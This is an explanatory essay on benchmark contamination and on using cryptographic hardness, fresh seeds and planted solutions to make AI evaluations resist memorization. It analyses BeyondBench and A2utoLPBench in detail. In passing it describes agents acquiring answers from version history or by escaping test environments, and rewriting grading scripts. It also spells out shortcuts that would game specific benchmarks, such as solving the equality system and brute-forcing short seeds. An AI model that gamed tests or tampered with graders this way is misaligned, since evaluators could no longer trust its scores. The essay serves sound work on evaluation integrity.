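# Can computational hardness make AI evaluations resistant to memorization and gaming?

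## Memorization, gaming and computational hardness

An AI benchmark is a set of problems with known answers. Readers take the percentage a model answers correctly as a measure of some skill, such as mathematical reasoning or programming. The score doesn't reliably measure that skill if the model got its answers another way, for instance because its training data contained the questions. Computational hardness is the property that some things are easy to make or check but infeasible to reverse. Cryptography depends on it, and some designers of AI tests have begun to use it, hoping that a model can then pass only by using the skill being tested.

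Suppose two models both score 92% on the same test, one by working out the answers and the other by recalling them. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) describes the same situation with two students, one of whom had the answer key beforehand. Nobody can tell the two apart from the score, because it depends only on their answers, which may be identical. Outsiders mostly can't check how a commercial model was prepared either, since they cannot inspect its training data.

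Talwar (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Evaluability*, turned this into a theorem. A learner and an evaluator both receive the same random sample of questions with their correct answers. The learner builds a model by any method. The evaluator sees the model's answers on the sample and has to estimate its accuracy on the whole population of questions. But the learner can always build a model that is right on the sample and wrong everywhere else, and the evaluator can't distinguish that model from a perfect one using the sample. Talwar proved that the evaluator can succeed only if some small set of *k* questions accounts for nearly all of what anyone will ask. A sample that grows slightly faster than *k* then covers nearly all of those questions, so a model that memorized the sample is accurate on nearly everything it will be asked. For example, a transit agency's chatbot has to give the correct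 price of a monthly pass, and it doesn't matter whether it memorized the price. Tests of reasoning mostly draw on populations far too large for a sample to cover in this way.

### Five routes to an answer

Contamination occurs when information relevant to the answer reaches a model by a route other than the skill being tested. Angulo and colleagues sort it into five types according to which remedy fails against each. In one type, the information arrives during the test run. In the other four, it arrives in training and concerns one of four things: the question itself, the material behind the question, the event that later settled the answer, or the whole family of questions.

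| Type | How the information arrives | A remedy that fails | What closes the route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | The training data contain the test questions, verbatim, translated or paraphrased | | Keeping the questions private; filtering the training data |
| Derivative | A private genetics test draws on published case reports, and the model trained on the reports | Keeping the questions private | Tracking sources; asking questions that no single source answers |
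| Temporal | A question asks which gene the older evidence points to, and the model trained after the gene's discovery | Tracking sources, which all predate the discovery | Asking about matters still unresolved at the end of training |
| Distributional | New word problems follow a template that the model has met many times | Writing new questions after training ended | Altering or regenerating problems while holding the skill fixed |
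| Acquired | The model finds the answer during the run, in a file, on the web or by breaking out of its test environment | Every remedy applied to training data | Isolating the run, cleaning the environment, reading the transcript |

Their central claim is that a private test set closes only the direct route. Secrecy keeps the questions out of the training data, but a model may still have seen case reports that were public before anyone wrote the test, news of a later discovery, or a familiar template. Secrecy also doesn't stop an agent with a web browser from finding answers that are reachable online. The claim applies most strongly to tests that experts write from published literature. Arithmetic puzzles generated by a program have no source documents and no later discoveries that could reveal the answers, so the derivative and temporal routes mostly disappear. The distributional route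 stays open, and it is awkward because nothing has leaked in the ordinary sense, yet a model may do well on new problems and still fail when someone changes the names or numbers.

Acquired contamination, unlike the other types, is a property of a single run, so a test designer cannot certify in advance that a future evaluator will switch off the network. It is similar to tampering with the grader, but Angulo and colleagues distinguish the two by what the intervention changes. A coding agent that finds the official fix in a project's version history has changed the information it has about the answer, which is acquired contamination. If it rewrites the script that checks its work, it is tampering, because it has changed how the scorer treats an answer that is already fixed. Isolation and transcript review address acquired contamination, while tampering calls for a better-designed scorer. Both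 count as gaming, which covers any action by a developer or a model that raises a score without improving the tested skill.

These categories are less distinct in practice than in their definitions. When two outside coders applied the scheme to system cards, benchmark papers and evaluation reports, they agreed poorly about acquired contamination, and ten of their eighteen remaining disagreements were about whether the category applied at all. A clearer finding from the same audit was that none of the 38 documents addressed all five types.

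### Who knows what

An AI evaluation involves three main parties. The test maker produces the problems, holds the answers and usually grades the responses. The developer trains the model and benefits from a high score. The model answers the questions and, if it has tools, may also act on its environment.

The test maker often uses a generator, a program that turns a random number (the seed) into a problem (an instance) and its correct answer. The test maker therefore knows the seed and the answers, but knows little about what the model trained on. Angulo and colleagues point out that an evaluator can check for distributional contamination by altering the problems and for acquired contamination by reading transcripts, but that checking for the other types often requires facts that only the developer has.

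Evaluators should assume that the developer has read everything public about the test, including the generator's code, and has trained on as many practice problems as it wanted to generate. The seed must therefore be kept from the developer. Developers can also misreport which model is answering. *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) studies a provider that silently swaps the advertised model for a cheaper one to save money. Before a test, a developer would instead be tempted to substitute a stronger or specially tuned model.

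The model has whatever information training left in its weights and whatever it can access during the run. Angulo and colleagues do not count instructions not to look for the answers as a control, because a test's integrity cannot depend on the model's obedience.

### Three tools from cryptography

A one-way function is easy to compute but infeasible to invert on typical outputs. In *Average-Case Complexity*, Bogdanov and Trevisan (2008) define it using a random string *x* of *n* bits. An efficient algorithm, meaning one that runs in polynomial time (a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of *n*), can compute *f*(*x*) from *x*. Given only *f*(*x*), however, any efficient algorithm's probability of finding an *x*′ with *f*(*x*′) = *f*(*x*) shrinks faster than 1 over any fixed power of *n*. Multiplying two primes is the usual candidate. Multiplying 7,919 by 6,997 to get 55,409,243 takes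 a minute on paper, while recovering the two factors by trying one prime after another takes 900 divisions. A computer does either instantly, but nobody has published a feasible way to factor such products on ordinary computers when they are several hundred digits long. A trapdoor function is a one-way function that becomes easy to invert for anyone who holds a particular secret.

Nobody has proved that any one-way function exists, so the known examples are only candidates, and every guarantee that rests on one-way functions is conditional. A proof would also show that P ≠ NP, meaning that some problems whose solutions are quick to check are not quick to solve. Bogdanov and Trevisan list the converse, whether P ≠ NP implies that one-way functions exist, as a long-standing open question.

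A pseudorandom generator stretches a short seed into a long output that no efficient program can tell from coin flips. Repeating the seed, so that 0110 becomes 01100110, does not qualify, because a simple program can compare the two halves. A good generator turns a 256-bit seed into millions of bits, enough to supply the numbers for thousands of test problems. Someone who has seen the first thousand problems gains no usable advantage in predicting the next. One-way functions are enough to build such generators.

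A commitment fixes a secret without revealing it. To commit to a message *m*, the test maker picks a random string *r* and publishes *c* = Hash(*m*, *r*), where Hash is a function that compresses any input into a short fingerprint. Later the test maker reveals *m* and *r*, and anyone can recompute *c* to check them. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (Balan, Learney and Wood, 2025) gives the two properties that make this useful. The scheme is hiding if *c* reveals nothing about *m*, and binding if nobody can open *c* to a different message. If the secret answer were 42 and the test maker published only Hash(42), a developer could hash every number up to a thousand and look for a match. A long random *r* makes that search infeasible. Binding stops the test maker from later claiming the answer was 43, because that would require finding an *r*′ with Hash(43,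 *r*′) = *c*, which is infeasible with a sound hash function. Test makers can also combine commitments with zero-knowledge proofs, which convince a checker that a statement about the secret is true without revealing anything else about it.

### Hard on average, at a given size

Theorists often call a problem hard when every efficient algorithm fails on some instances. This worst-case hardness is of little use to a test maker, because a shortcut that solves 70% of the generated problems scores 70%, however hard the rest are. The test maker needs average-case hardness, where efficient algorithms fail on a large share of the instances the generator produces. Impagliazzo (1995) explains in *A Personal View of Average-Case Complexity* that two problems can be equally hard in the worst case, yet one of them may be solved quickly on most of the instances that come up in practice.

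Impagliazzo illustrates the point with Professor Grouse, a schoolteacher who wants to humiliate the young Gauss with problems that Grouse can solve and Gauss cannot. For all anyone has proved, hard problems might exist but be so difficult to find that Grouse needs a week to come up with one that takes Gauss a day. Or they might be easy to produce, but only without their answers, so Grouse could stump Gauss but couldn't show the class a solution. A one-way function *f* avoids both difficulties. Grouse picks *x*, computes *y* = *f*(*x*), and asks for any input that *f* maps to *y*. Grouse already knows that *x* is one answer. An answer chosen first, with the problem built around it, is called a planted solution.

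Hardness claims are also usually asymptotic. They describe how the work grows as instances get larger, not how much work any one size takes, but a test has a fixed size. RSA, a widely used encryption scheme that is only as strong as the factoring problem it relies on, shows the difference. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that in September 2026 an Anthropic researcher used the company's Claude model and idle graphics processors to factor an 896-bit RSA number. *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that in November AI agents at Google DeepMind, working with cryptographers, found attacks on 1024-bit keys that need fewer resources, while keys of 2048 bits and more remained secure. Neither result refutes the conjecture that factoring is hard asymptotically, but both matter a good deal to anyone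 who chose keys of those sizes. Impagliazzo had warned in 1995 that nobody could choose key sizes sure to be safe twenty years later. In December 2026 US agencies said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use, according to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026), though experts in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) see no evidence that AI has cracked modern encryption.

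### Solvable, but without a shortcut

A shortcut is a way to reach the right answer without doing the computation the test maker wants to measure. To resist shortcuts and remain usable, a test must meet three conditions. A model with the skill must be able to finish the intended solution within the time and text it is allowed. Every shortcut must take more computation than the intended solution or succeed no more often than guessing, which is 25% of the time on a question with four options. Grading must take few enough resources that people will run the test at scale.

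Existing proposals address parts of this problem. *BeyondBench* (2025) generates algorithmic problems at three levels of difficulty, accounts for how much text a model can produce, and uses automatic solvers to confirm that each problem has a single solution or to list all of them. These measures address feasibility and grading, but a problem with a single solution can still have a shortcut. In *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant*, Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues (2026) call for test data that are "unlearnable, but support inference", so that a model could answer the questions but gain nothing from training on them. They hope to achieve this by exploiting differences between how language models run in training and in use. If they succeeded, training on the test data would no longer help, but a model that had learned the problem template elsewhere would keep its advantage.

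Asking a model to invert a one-way function *f*, as Grouse did, rules out shortcuts, but on large instances it doesn't distinguish strong models from weak ones. Grading takes only a single evaluation of *f*. However, a model running within a fixed compute budget is itself an efficient algorithm, so by the definition of a one-way function, its chance of success is negligible once the instances are large enough. The best and worst models therefore both score about zero.

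Switching to problems that a good model can solve gives up the guarantee of hardness. One-wayness is a claim about all efficient algorithms, including the intended solution, so it cannot rule out only the shortcuts. The test maker would want a finer claim, for example that the intended method takes *n*² steps and no method takes fewer. The theory behind one-way functions does not distinguish running times that finely; Impagliazzo explicitly sets aside whether an algorithm taking *n*¹⁰⁰ steps would be feasible in practice.

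Cryptography can make a problem easy for some people and infeasible for others. Impagliazzo notes that with public-key methods, Grouse could arrange for every pupil except Gauss to solve the problems in class. But the other pupils would succeed only because they had a secret key, and Gauss would still be the best mathematician in the room. This kind of hardness separates people who hold a secret from people who don't, so it is a poor way to measure skill. A test maker can instead use it to protect secrets that the model doesn't need in order to solve the problem, such as a seed or an answer key, while keeping the problem itself feasible.

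## What a freshly generated test guarantees

A test maker who generates new problems for every evaluation can prove that a model has almost certainly not seen them before. The proof assumes that nobody can guess the generator's seed and that the generator can produce an enormous number of different problems, but real tests often break these assumptions.

### From seed to answer

The test maker draws a secret seed, say 256 random bits, and a pseudorandom generator stretches it into a long stream of bits. The problem generator reads this stream a few bits at a time to set parameters, such as the length of a list and the numbers in it. It inserts the parameters into a text template, and an ordinary program computes the answer. For example, if the list is 3, 9, 4, 7, 8, the problem might be to find the length of the longest increasing subsequence, which is the longest rising sequence that can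 be formed by reading the list from left to right and skipping numbers where needed. The answer is 4, from 3, 4, 7, 8.

Only the first step, choosing the seed, is random, so the same seed always produces the same test and answers. The test maker can therefore store a 32-byte seed instead of thousands of problems, and an auditor who later receives the seed can rebuild the whole test. But anyone who gets the seed before the test is given can also generate the answers.

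### The chance of a repeat

Suppose *L* problems from the generator have leaked and the model has memorized all of them. The test maker now draws *m* new problems. Suppose also that the generator can produce *S* different problems, all equally likely, and, for now, that its bits are truly random.

1. A given test problem matches a given leaked problem with probability 1/*S*, because the test problem is equally likely to be any of the *S* and doesn't depend on what leaked.
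2. There are *L* × *m* ways to pair a leaked problem with a test problem.
3. The chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances. The chance of any repeat is therefore at most *Lm*/*S*.

With a million leaked problems and a test of 1,000, *Lm* is a billion. The bound is about 0.23 if *S* is 2³² (about 4.3 billion) and about 3 in 10³⁰ if *S* is 2¹²⁸.

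A single repeat has little effect on a score, though. On average, a fraction *L*/*S* of the test questions are repeats. For *S* = 2³², that is 0.023%, or about one question in 4,000. Memorization can noticeably inflate a score only when the leaked problems make up a sizeable fraction of all the problems the generator can produce.

The assumption that all problems are equally likely matters more. A generator with 2¹²⁸ possible problems protects very little if it outputs the same problem half the time. When problems are not equally likely, the bound still holds with 1/*S* replaced by the probability of the most likely problem.

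### Why pseudorandom bits are good enough

A 256-bit seed can produce at most 2²⁵⁶ different streams, a tiny fraction of all streams a million bits long. So the bits are not truly random, and in principle some pattern could connect the leaked problems to the test. Cryptographers address this with a reduction, which shows that anyone who could exploit such a pattern could also break the pseudorandom generator.

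*Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) defines a distinguisher as a procedure *D* that reads a string of bits and outputs 0 or 1. A generator *G* is ε-pseudorandom against a class of distinguishers if every *D* in the class satisfies

|Pr[*D*(*G*(*s*)) = 1] − Pr[*D*(*r*) = 1]| ≤ ε,

where *s* is a random seed and *r* is a truly random string as long as *G*'s output. For a good generator, ε is negligible for every efficient *D*.

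Now imagine a developer whose training method gets more out of leaked problems when the bits are pseudorandom. Say the trained model scores above 80% with probability 0.6 in that case, but only 0.3 when the bits are truly random. Anyone could turn this method into a distinguisher:

1. Take a string of unknown origin, and use the first part to generate *L* problems with answers and the rest to generate *m* test problems.
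2. Train a model on the *L* problems with the developer's method.
3. Grade the model on the *m* test problems.
4. Output 1 if it scores above 80%, and 0 otherwise.

The gap between the two cases is 0.3, which is not negligible. Every step is efficient if the training method and the problem generator are, so such a method can exist only if the pseudorandom generator is flawed. With a good pseudorandom generator, leaked problems therefore help an efficient learner no more than the same number of truly random problems would, apart from a negligible difference.

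*Is Randomness Necessary for Adaptive Data Analysis?* (2026) applies the same reasoning to statistics. An analyst asks a series of questions about a dataset, and a mechanism uses random bits to answer them. If an analyst with limited computing power could force a badly wrong answer only when the bits were pseudorandom, then anyone could distinguish pseudorandom bits from truly random ones by simulating the exchange and checking the answers against fresh data.

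The distinguisher for an AI test contains an entire training run, but it still counts as efficient because even 10²⁷ operations is only about 2⁹⁰, far below the 2²⁵⁶ possible seeds. The test maker needs a cryptographic generator. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* distinguishes these from a second kind of generator, which may use more time than the distinguishers it fools. The second kind wouldn't work here because developers have far more computing power than test makers. Cryptographic generators exist if and only if one-way functions do, so this guarantee is conditional too. The default random-number functions in many programming languages aren't cryptographic, and language models can learn to predict some weak generators.

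### BeyondBench

The largest worked example is *BeyondBench*, which Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues presented at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2026. It has 44 tasks in three suites. The easy suite has 29 tasks, such as sorting, counting and averaging. The medium suite has 5 tasks with 49 variations, and in each the model must find the next number in a sequence. The hard suite has 10 tasks with 68 variations, including Sudoku, graph coloring and the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of discs between pegs. The public package has since grown to 79 tasks.

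Each task has its own generator, which works out the correct answers by direct calculation for arithmetic and with a solver for puzzles. To make a Sudoku, the generator fills in a grid and then removes numbers one at a time. After each removal, the solver looks for solutions. If it finds a second one, it stops and the generator puts the number back. Some puzzles have many solutions. For example, there are 92 ways to place eight queens on a chessboard so that none attacks another, so the code lists them all and accepts any.

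The generator also keeps problems short enough for the model to answer. Solving a Tower of Hanoi with *n* discs takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, and writing each move takes about 12 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), so eight discs need roughly 3,060 tokens. If the expected answer length exceeds 85% of the model's token limit, the generator shrinks the problem.

Srivastava and colleagues claim that every task has more than 10¹⁵ possible problems. Assuming a training corpus of fewer than 10¹² entries, they conclude that the chance of a match is below 10¹²/10¹⁵, or one in a thousand. But this bound, *L*/*S*, is for a single problem. They gave the open models 1,000 problems per variation, and for a test of that size the bound on the chance of at least one match, *Lm*/*S*, is 1, which is uninformative. Repeats would still barely affect the scores, since even in this extreme case they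 would make up only 0.1% of the test on average. Whether *S* is really 10¹⁵ matters much more.

### Seeds that anyone can guess

All the main *BeyondBench* results use seed 42. The code is public, and Srivastava and colleagues published the seeds and parameter ranges so that others could rebuild every problem. Using the same seed makes comparisons fair because all models face the same questions, but it also makes the published test a fixed one. This poses little danger for models released before the benchmark, but any later developer can generate the questions with their answers. An agent with internet access and a code interpreter could do the same during its own evaluation by installing the package. Evaluators can easily remedy this by choosing a new seed and keeping it secret, ideally drawing it only after the developer has finalized the model.

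A secret seed also fails if it is short, because a developer can generate a problem from every possible seed. There are about 4.3 billion 32-bit seeds. At one millisecond per problem, this would take about 50 days on a single processor core, or 1.2 hours on 1,000 cores. Srivastava and colleagues report that their code generates and checks 10,000 problems a second on one core, which would cut those times to 5 days and 7 minutes. At 200 bytes each, the problems would fill about 860 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard disk.

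If one short seed produces the whole test, a single leaked question is enough to expose the rest. The developer tries seeds until one reproduces that question, then uses it to generate the others. Each additional bit in the seed doubles the work. With 128-bit seeds, a billion cores each generating 10,000 problems a second would need about 10¹⁸ years to try them all.

### Templates with few problems

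A long seed can't produce more distinct problems than the template allows. The 10¹⁵ figure in *BeyondBench* counts combinations of parameters and seeds, but many combinations can produce the same problem. The figure is too low for the tasks built on lists, since there are more than 10²⁶ ordered lists of just eight different integers between −1,000 and 1,000. It is much too high for several other tasks, as the appendix shows.

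| Task | What varies | Different problems |
|---|---|---|
| Subtraction, division and other tasks on two numbers | Two numbers, each between minus a million and a million | About 4 × 10¹² |
| Geometric sequences | 10 first terms, 8 ratios and the length | 73,920 by the appendix's count, but only 80 before varying the length |
| Tower of Hanoi | 3 to 8 discs, the peg labels and the notation | About 288 |
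| Queens on an empty board | The size of the board | One per size |

According to the main text, random starting positions give the Tower of Hanoi more than 10¹⁸ problems, but the generator in the appendix always stacks every disc on the first peg. A model trained on a few thousand puzzles from this generator would have seen essentially every puzzle it can produce, and the solutions for all six sizes total only 498 moves.

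In the comparison task, which asks which of two numbers is larger, some problems are much more likely to appear than others. The generator makes the numbers equal a third of the time, but the widest range contains only about two million equal pairs. If a million of those pairs leaked, they would cover half of the equal cases, or a sixth of the whole comparison test, even though the task has trillions of possible problems. Recognizing equal numbers doesn't require memorization, but the same flaw would matter in a harder task.

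### Problems with wrong or ambiguous answers

A freshly generated test is little use if its answer key is wrong, and nobody can check a million generated problems by hand. Sequence problems are especially risky because different rules can fit the same terms. The numbers 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 continue with 32 if the rule is doubling, but with 31 if the rule is a certain polynomial of degree four. Srivastava and colleagues prove that each of their sequences has a unique next term, but the proof assumes the type of rule is known, so it doesn't guarantee a unique answer for a model that has to infer the rule from the numbers. Some of their sequences show only five terms, and a polynomial of degree four or less can fit any five terms. They also describe a filter that rejects ambiguous sequences, but it can only compare the rules on its list.

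In the published results for the same suite, no model gave its answer in the required format on more than 92.00% of the medium problems, and most models, from a Qwen2.5 model with half a billion parameters to GPT-5, reached exactly 92.00%. Models this different are unlikely to fail on the same 8% by coincidence, so a fault in the problems or in the program that reads the answers seems more likely.

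Small errors can also distort scores. In one easy task, the model must sum the positions at which a list reaches its maximum. The formula in *BeyondBench* numbers the positions from 1, while the prompt numbers them from 0. If the grader had used the formula, it would have rejected nearly every correct answer and lowered a perfect model's score on the easy suite by about 3 points. It evidently used the prompt's numbering, since GPT-5 scored 94.8% on this task when it could run code.

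A second, independent solution catches many such errors. *AlgoBench* (2026), a set of 598 generated programming problems, includes reference solutions and brute-force oracles, which are slow programs that try every possibility. A test maker can run the two on small cases and discard any problem where their outputs differ.

### Scores with and without tools

*BeyondBench* covers 101 models, 85 of them open. Srivastava and colleagues also measured the effect of giving some of the models a calculator, a Python interpreter and web search. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are weak evidence of what current models can do.

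| Model | Hard suite, no tools | Hard suite, all tools | Overall, no tools | Overall, all tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50.3% | 71.7% | 66.8% | 83.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 41.4% | 69.3% | 65.8% | 81.7% |
| GPT-5-nano | 22.3% | 69.8% | 38.1% | 82.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 59.6% | 71.4% | 76.1% | 83.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 42.1% | 61.2% | 61.1% | 74.3% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 33.6% | 45.2% | 53.3% | 62.5% |

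GPT-5 beats the much smaller GPT-5-nano by almost 29 points without tools, but by less than 2 with them. The code interpreter accounts for most of the change. On full-size Sudoku, GPT-5 went from 12.3% to 67.2% once it could run code. Access to an interpreter changes the skill being tested from carrying out a long search unaided to writing a short program, even though the problems are equally fresh.

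Tool access also affects the ranking. On the *BeyondBench* leaderboard, GPT-5 with tools scores 7.6 points higher than GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, without tools. When neither has tools, GPT-OSS-120B leads by about 9 points, and when both have them, they are practically tied. Srivastava and colleagues suggest that proprietary models may owe their lead to innovations beyond scale, possibly including internal tool use. On these figures, tool access alone explains GPT-5's lead over GPT-OSS-120B.

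Giving a model web search is a more direct check on freshness. Search raised GPT-5's scores by 16 to 17 points on three sets of published mathematics problems, but by no more than about 1.5 points on the hard suite. This is good evidence that a model couldn't look up the answers to generated problems online, at least if it didn't run the generator.

### Recall and learning

The repeat bound covers only exact repeats. Relabeling the digits of a Sudoku and rearranging its rows and columns in the permitted ways yields up to 9! × 6⁸ × 2, or about 1.2 trillion, different-looking puzzles with the same underlying logic. Srivastava and colleagues list this kind of rewriting as one of their three guarantees against contamination. It makes *S* larger, but a model that has learned to recognize the equivalent puzzles has in effect seen all of them once it has seen one.

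The pseudorandomness argument has the same limit. It shows that leaked problems are no more useful than truly random problems from the same generator, but those may be very useful as practice. To measure how much such practice helps, Srivastava and colleagues trained five models on 66,000 problems from seed 123 and tested them on seed 42. The overall score of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, rose from 36.1% to 57.4%. They state that using different seeds ruled out any overlap, but this can't be true of a task with only 288 possible problems, so recall may explain a little of the gain. Most tasks have far too many possible problems for recall to explain the rest. They regard such gains as "genuine algorithmic learning", which the benchmark is supposed to reward. They may be right, but *Lm*/*S* would be just as small if a model had learned patterns in the template instead of how to solve the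 problems.

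## Building problems backwards from their answers

Most generators make a problem first and then run a solver to find its answer. This limits the test to problems the test maker can solve, and a bug in the solver can put wrong answers in the answer key. With a planted solution, the test maker avoids both difficulties by choosing the answer first, as Professor Grouse did, building the problem around it, and keeping it as the answer key.

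Szeider (2026) planted solutions in many of the harder versions of 64 logic, graph and scheduling puzzles in *ASP-Bench*, because checking that constraints allow a known solution takes less computation than finding a solution to arbitrary constraints. *Toward Evaluation Frameworks for Multi-Agent Scientific AI Systems* (Abram, 2026) recommends the same method for physics. The test maker takes a model whose phase diagram is already known, rewrites its equations in different coordinates and asks the AI system for the phase boundaries. The test maker is certain of the answer, but the AI system is unlikely to find it by looking up the original model.

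The danger is that the construction leaves a pattern in the problem that opens a shortcut to the answer.

### A linear program with a known optimum

Solving a linear program means finding the quantities that make one weighted sum as large as possible while keeping other weighted sums within limits. The usual example is a factory deciding how much of each product to make from limited supplies of labor and steel. *A2utoLPBench* (Ren, Han and colleagues, 2026) generates such programs backwards from their answers. A language model turns each program into a word problem, and the AI agent under test has to write code that solves it and report the best total.

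The generator randomly picks a list of quantities *x*, a table *A* showing how much of each resource one unit of each product uses, and a list λ of positive weights, one for each resource. It computes the resource limits *b* = *Ax* and the profits per unit *c* = *A*ᵀλ, where *A*ᵀ is *A* with its rows and columns swapped. The agent receives *A*, *b* and *c*, but not *x* or λ. The correct answer is *c*ᵀ*x*, the total profit from the quantities chosen at the start.

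Take *A* = [[1, 2], [3, 1]], *x* = (2, 3) and λ = (1, 2).

1. The limits are 1×2 + 2×3 = 8 and 3×2 + 1×3 = 9, so *b* = (8, 9).
2. The profits are 1×1 + 3×2 = 7 and 2×1 + 1×2 = 4, so *c* = (7, 4).
3. The answer is 7×2 + 4×3 = 26.

The agent therefore has to maximize 7*x*₁ + 4*x*₂ subject to *x*₁ + 2*x*₂ ≤ 8 and 3*x*₁ + *x*₂ ≤ 9, with neither quantity negative. The weights λ show that nothing beats 26. Adding the first constraint to twice the second gives

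7*x*₁ + 4*x*₂ = (*x*₁ + 2*x*₂) + 2(3*x*₁ + *x*₂) ≤ 8 + 2×9 = 26.

The same argument works at any size. Ren and colleagues prove this with the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions, the standard test of optimality. They also ran an ordinary solver on all 256 problems in their release, and its answer matched the planted one every time.

### Two ways to skip the optimization

Linear programming is harder than solving equations because nobody knows in advance which limits will matter. In the best plan, some resources usually run out while others are left over, and some products aren't worth making. With 40 products and 40 resources, there are about 10²³ such combinations, although good algorithms examine only a tiny fraction of them.

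In these generated problems, every resource runs out exactly, because the generator sets *b* equal to *Ax*. Ren and colleagues use this fact to certify the answer. It also gives the answer away, as a line of algebra shows. Change every ≤ to = and let *z* be any solution of *Az* = *b*. Then

*c*ᵀ*z* = λᵀ*Az* = λᵀ*b* = λᵀ*Ax* = *c*ᵀ*x*.

So *z* gives exactly the planted total, and finding it doesn't require λ. In the example, a student would solve *x*₁ + 2*x*₂ = 8 and 3*x*₁ + *x*₂ = 9, get *x*₁ = 2 and *x*₂ = 3, and compute 26 without optimizing anything.

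A second shortcut is possible because the grader accepts any answer within 1% of the true one. A solver can multiply the sum of the numbers in *b* by the sum of the numbers in *c*, then divide by the sum of the numbers in *A*. This would give the exact answer if all the entries of *A* were equal. The generator draws them from 1 to 5, but the differences average out as the table grows, so the shortcut works best on the largest problems, which are supposed to be the hardest. In the small example, the estimate is 17 × 11 / 7 ≈ 26.7, which is 2.7% too high and would fail. With the published ranges for *A*, *x* and λ, the typical error is about 9% divided by the square root of the number of entries in *A*. For a 40-by-40 table that is about 0.2%, so the estimate would pass nearly every time.

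Both shortcuts have simple remedies. The generator could give some resources a weight of zero and a limit above what *x* uses. It could also set some quantities to zero and lower the profit on those products. The proof still holds, and the solver then has to find out which limits matter. A tolerance of 0.01%, which Ren and colleagues already use for their own solver check, would reject the estimate from sums on almost every large problem.

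The benchmark mainly tests whether an agent can read a long problem and write working code. The prompts tell the models to call a standard solver, which does the optimizing, so solving equations instead would save little work. But the shortcuts also let an agent avoid some of the mistakes the benchmark is meant to catch. Ren and colleagues list typical ones: minimizing instead of maximizing, reversing a constraint, swapping the rows and columns of *A*, and dropping a constraint. An agent that solves *Az* = *b* can't make the first two mistakes, and swapping rows and columns doesn't change the sum of a table.

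The published scores also depend on the model tested and the wording of the problems, as well as their size. On word problems written by MiMo-V2.5, DeepSeek-V4 scored 100% at the four smallest sizes, from 2 products and 3 resources to 10 and 12, about 95% in the middle range, and 8.3% at 40 by 40. On the same 40-by-40 problems, MiMo-V2.5 scored 91.7% and Qwen3.5 scored 87.5%. When DeepSeek-V4 wrote the word problems, all four models tested scored 100% at 20 by 20, 75% at 30 by 30 and 0% at 40 by 40. The same generator produced the mathematics for both batches, so the wording must account for much of the difference. One possible cause is the layout, since some descriptions put all the limits at the end and others put each limit next to its row. A 40-by-40 problem contains 1,680 numbers, but an ordinary solver handles it almost instantly, so the drop at that size probably reflects trouble copying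 the numbers into code more than trouble with linear programming.

### NP-complete problems with easy instances

Linear programs have efficient algorithms, so a test maker who wants harder problems could use NP-complete ones. The solutions to an NP-complete problem are quick to check, and every other problem whose solutions are quick to check can be translated into it. If P ≠ NP, no efficient algorithm solves every instance of an NP-complete problem, but the instances that a generator produces may all be easy.

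The standard example is 3-SAT. An instance has *n* variables, each true or false, and a list of clauses. Each clause joins three literals, which are variables or their negations, as in "*x*₁ or not *x*₂ or *x*₅". The task is to set the variables so that every clause has at least one true literal. Generating clauses at random often fails to produce a usable problem, because a large random formula with more than about 4.27 clauses per variable almost certainly has no solution. Jia, Moore and Strain (2005), in *Generating Hard Satisfiable Formulas by Hiding Solutions Deceptively*, point out that generating large formulas near this threshold and discarding the unsolvable ones isn't feasible, because telling solvable formulas from unsolvable ones is itself the hard problem.

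Planting gets around this. The generator picks a hidden assignment of true and false, draws random clauses and keeps only those that the assignment satisfies. Unfortunately, this leaves a pattern that anyone can count:

1. For any three variables there are eight possible clauses, because each variable can appear plain or negated.
2. In one of the eight, all three literals disagree with the hidden assignment. The generator rejects that clause.
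3. Of the other seven, one has three literals that agree with the assignment, three have two, and three have one.
4. That makes 3 + 6 + 3 = 12 agreeing literals out of 21, or 4/7.

A solver can therefore guess each variable by majority vote in one pass through the formula. If *x*₁ appears plain more often than negated, the solver sets it to true, and otherwise to false. Suppose each variable appears 200 times. On average, about 114 of those appearances agree with the hidden assignment, with a standard deviation of 7. The vote is wrong only if fewer than 100 agree, which is about two standard deviations below the average, so this method recovers about 98% of the variables.

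Two hundred appearances per variable means a very dense formula, with about 67 clauses per variable. Near the threshold of 4.27, a variable appears only about 13 times and the vote is right about 70% of the time. That gives a search program a much better start than random guesses, though it doesn't solve the formula. *On the random satisfiable process* (2008) proves that, for dense random formulas guaranteed to have a solution, with high probability every solution differs from the majority vote on only a small fraction of the variables. That fraction shrinks exponentially as the formula gets denser.

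### Hiding the answer better

Researchers who needed hard test cases for their own solvers ran into this problem two decades ago. Achlioptas, Jia and Moore (2004), in *Hiding Satisfying Assignments*, hid two solutions, an assignment and its opposite, by keeping only clauses that satisfy both. Every literal that agrees with one solution disagrees with the other, so the vote comes out even. The local search program WalkSAT still solved these formulas in polynomial time. They had expected local search programs, which start from a random assignment and flip variables one at a time, to wander until they chanced to get near one of the solutions. Instead, once WalkSAT had set a few variables to match one solution, it tended to set the neighboring variables to match it too.

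Jia and colleagues went back to hiding a single assignment but changed how often each kind of clause appears. If *t* of a clause's literals agree with the assignment, the generator picks that clause with probability proportional to *q*ᵗ, where *q* is a number below 1. This makes clauses with many agreeing literals rarer. The share of all literals that agree is then

(1 + *q*)² / (3 + 3*q* + *q*²).

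At *q* = 1 this is 4/7, as before. At *q* ≈ 0.618 it is one half, so a majority vote gives no information about the solution. For smaller *q* it drops below one half, and the vote leads away from the solution. Jia and colleagues called such formulas deceptive.

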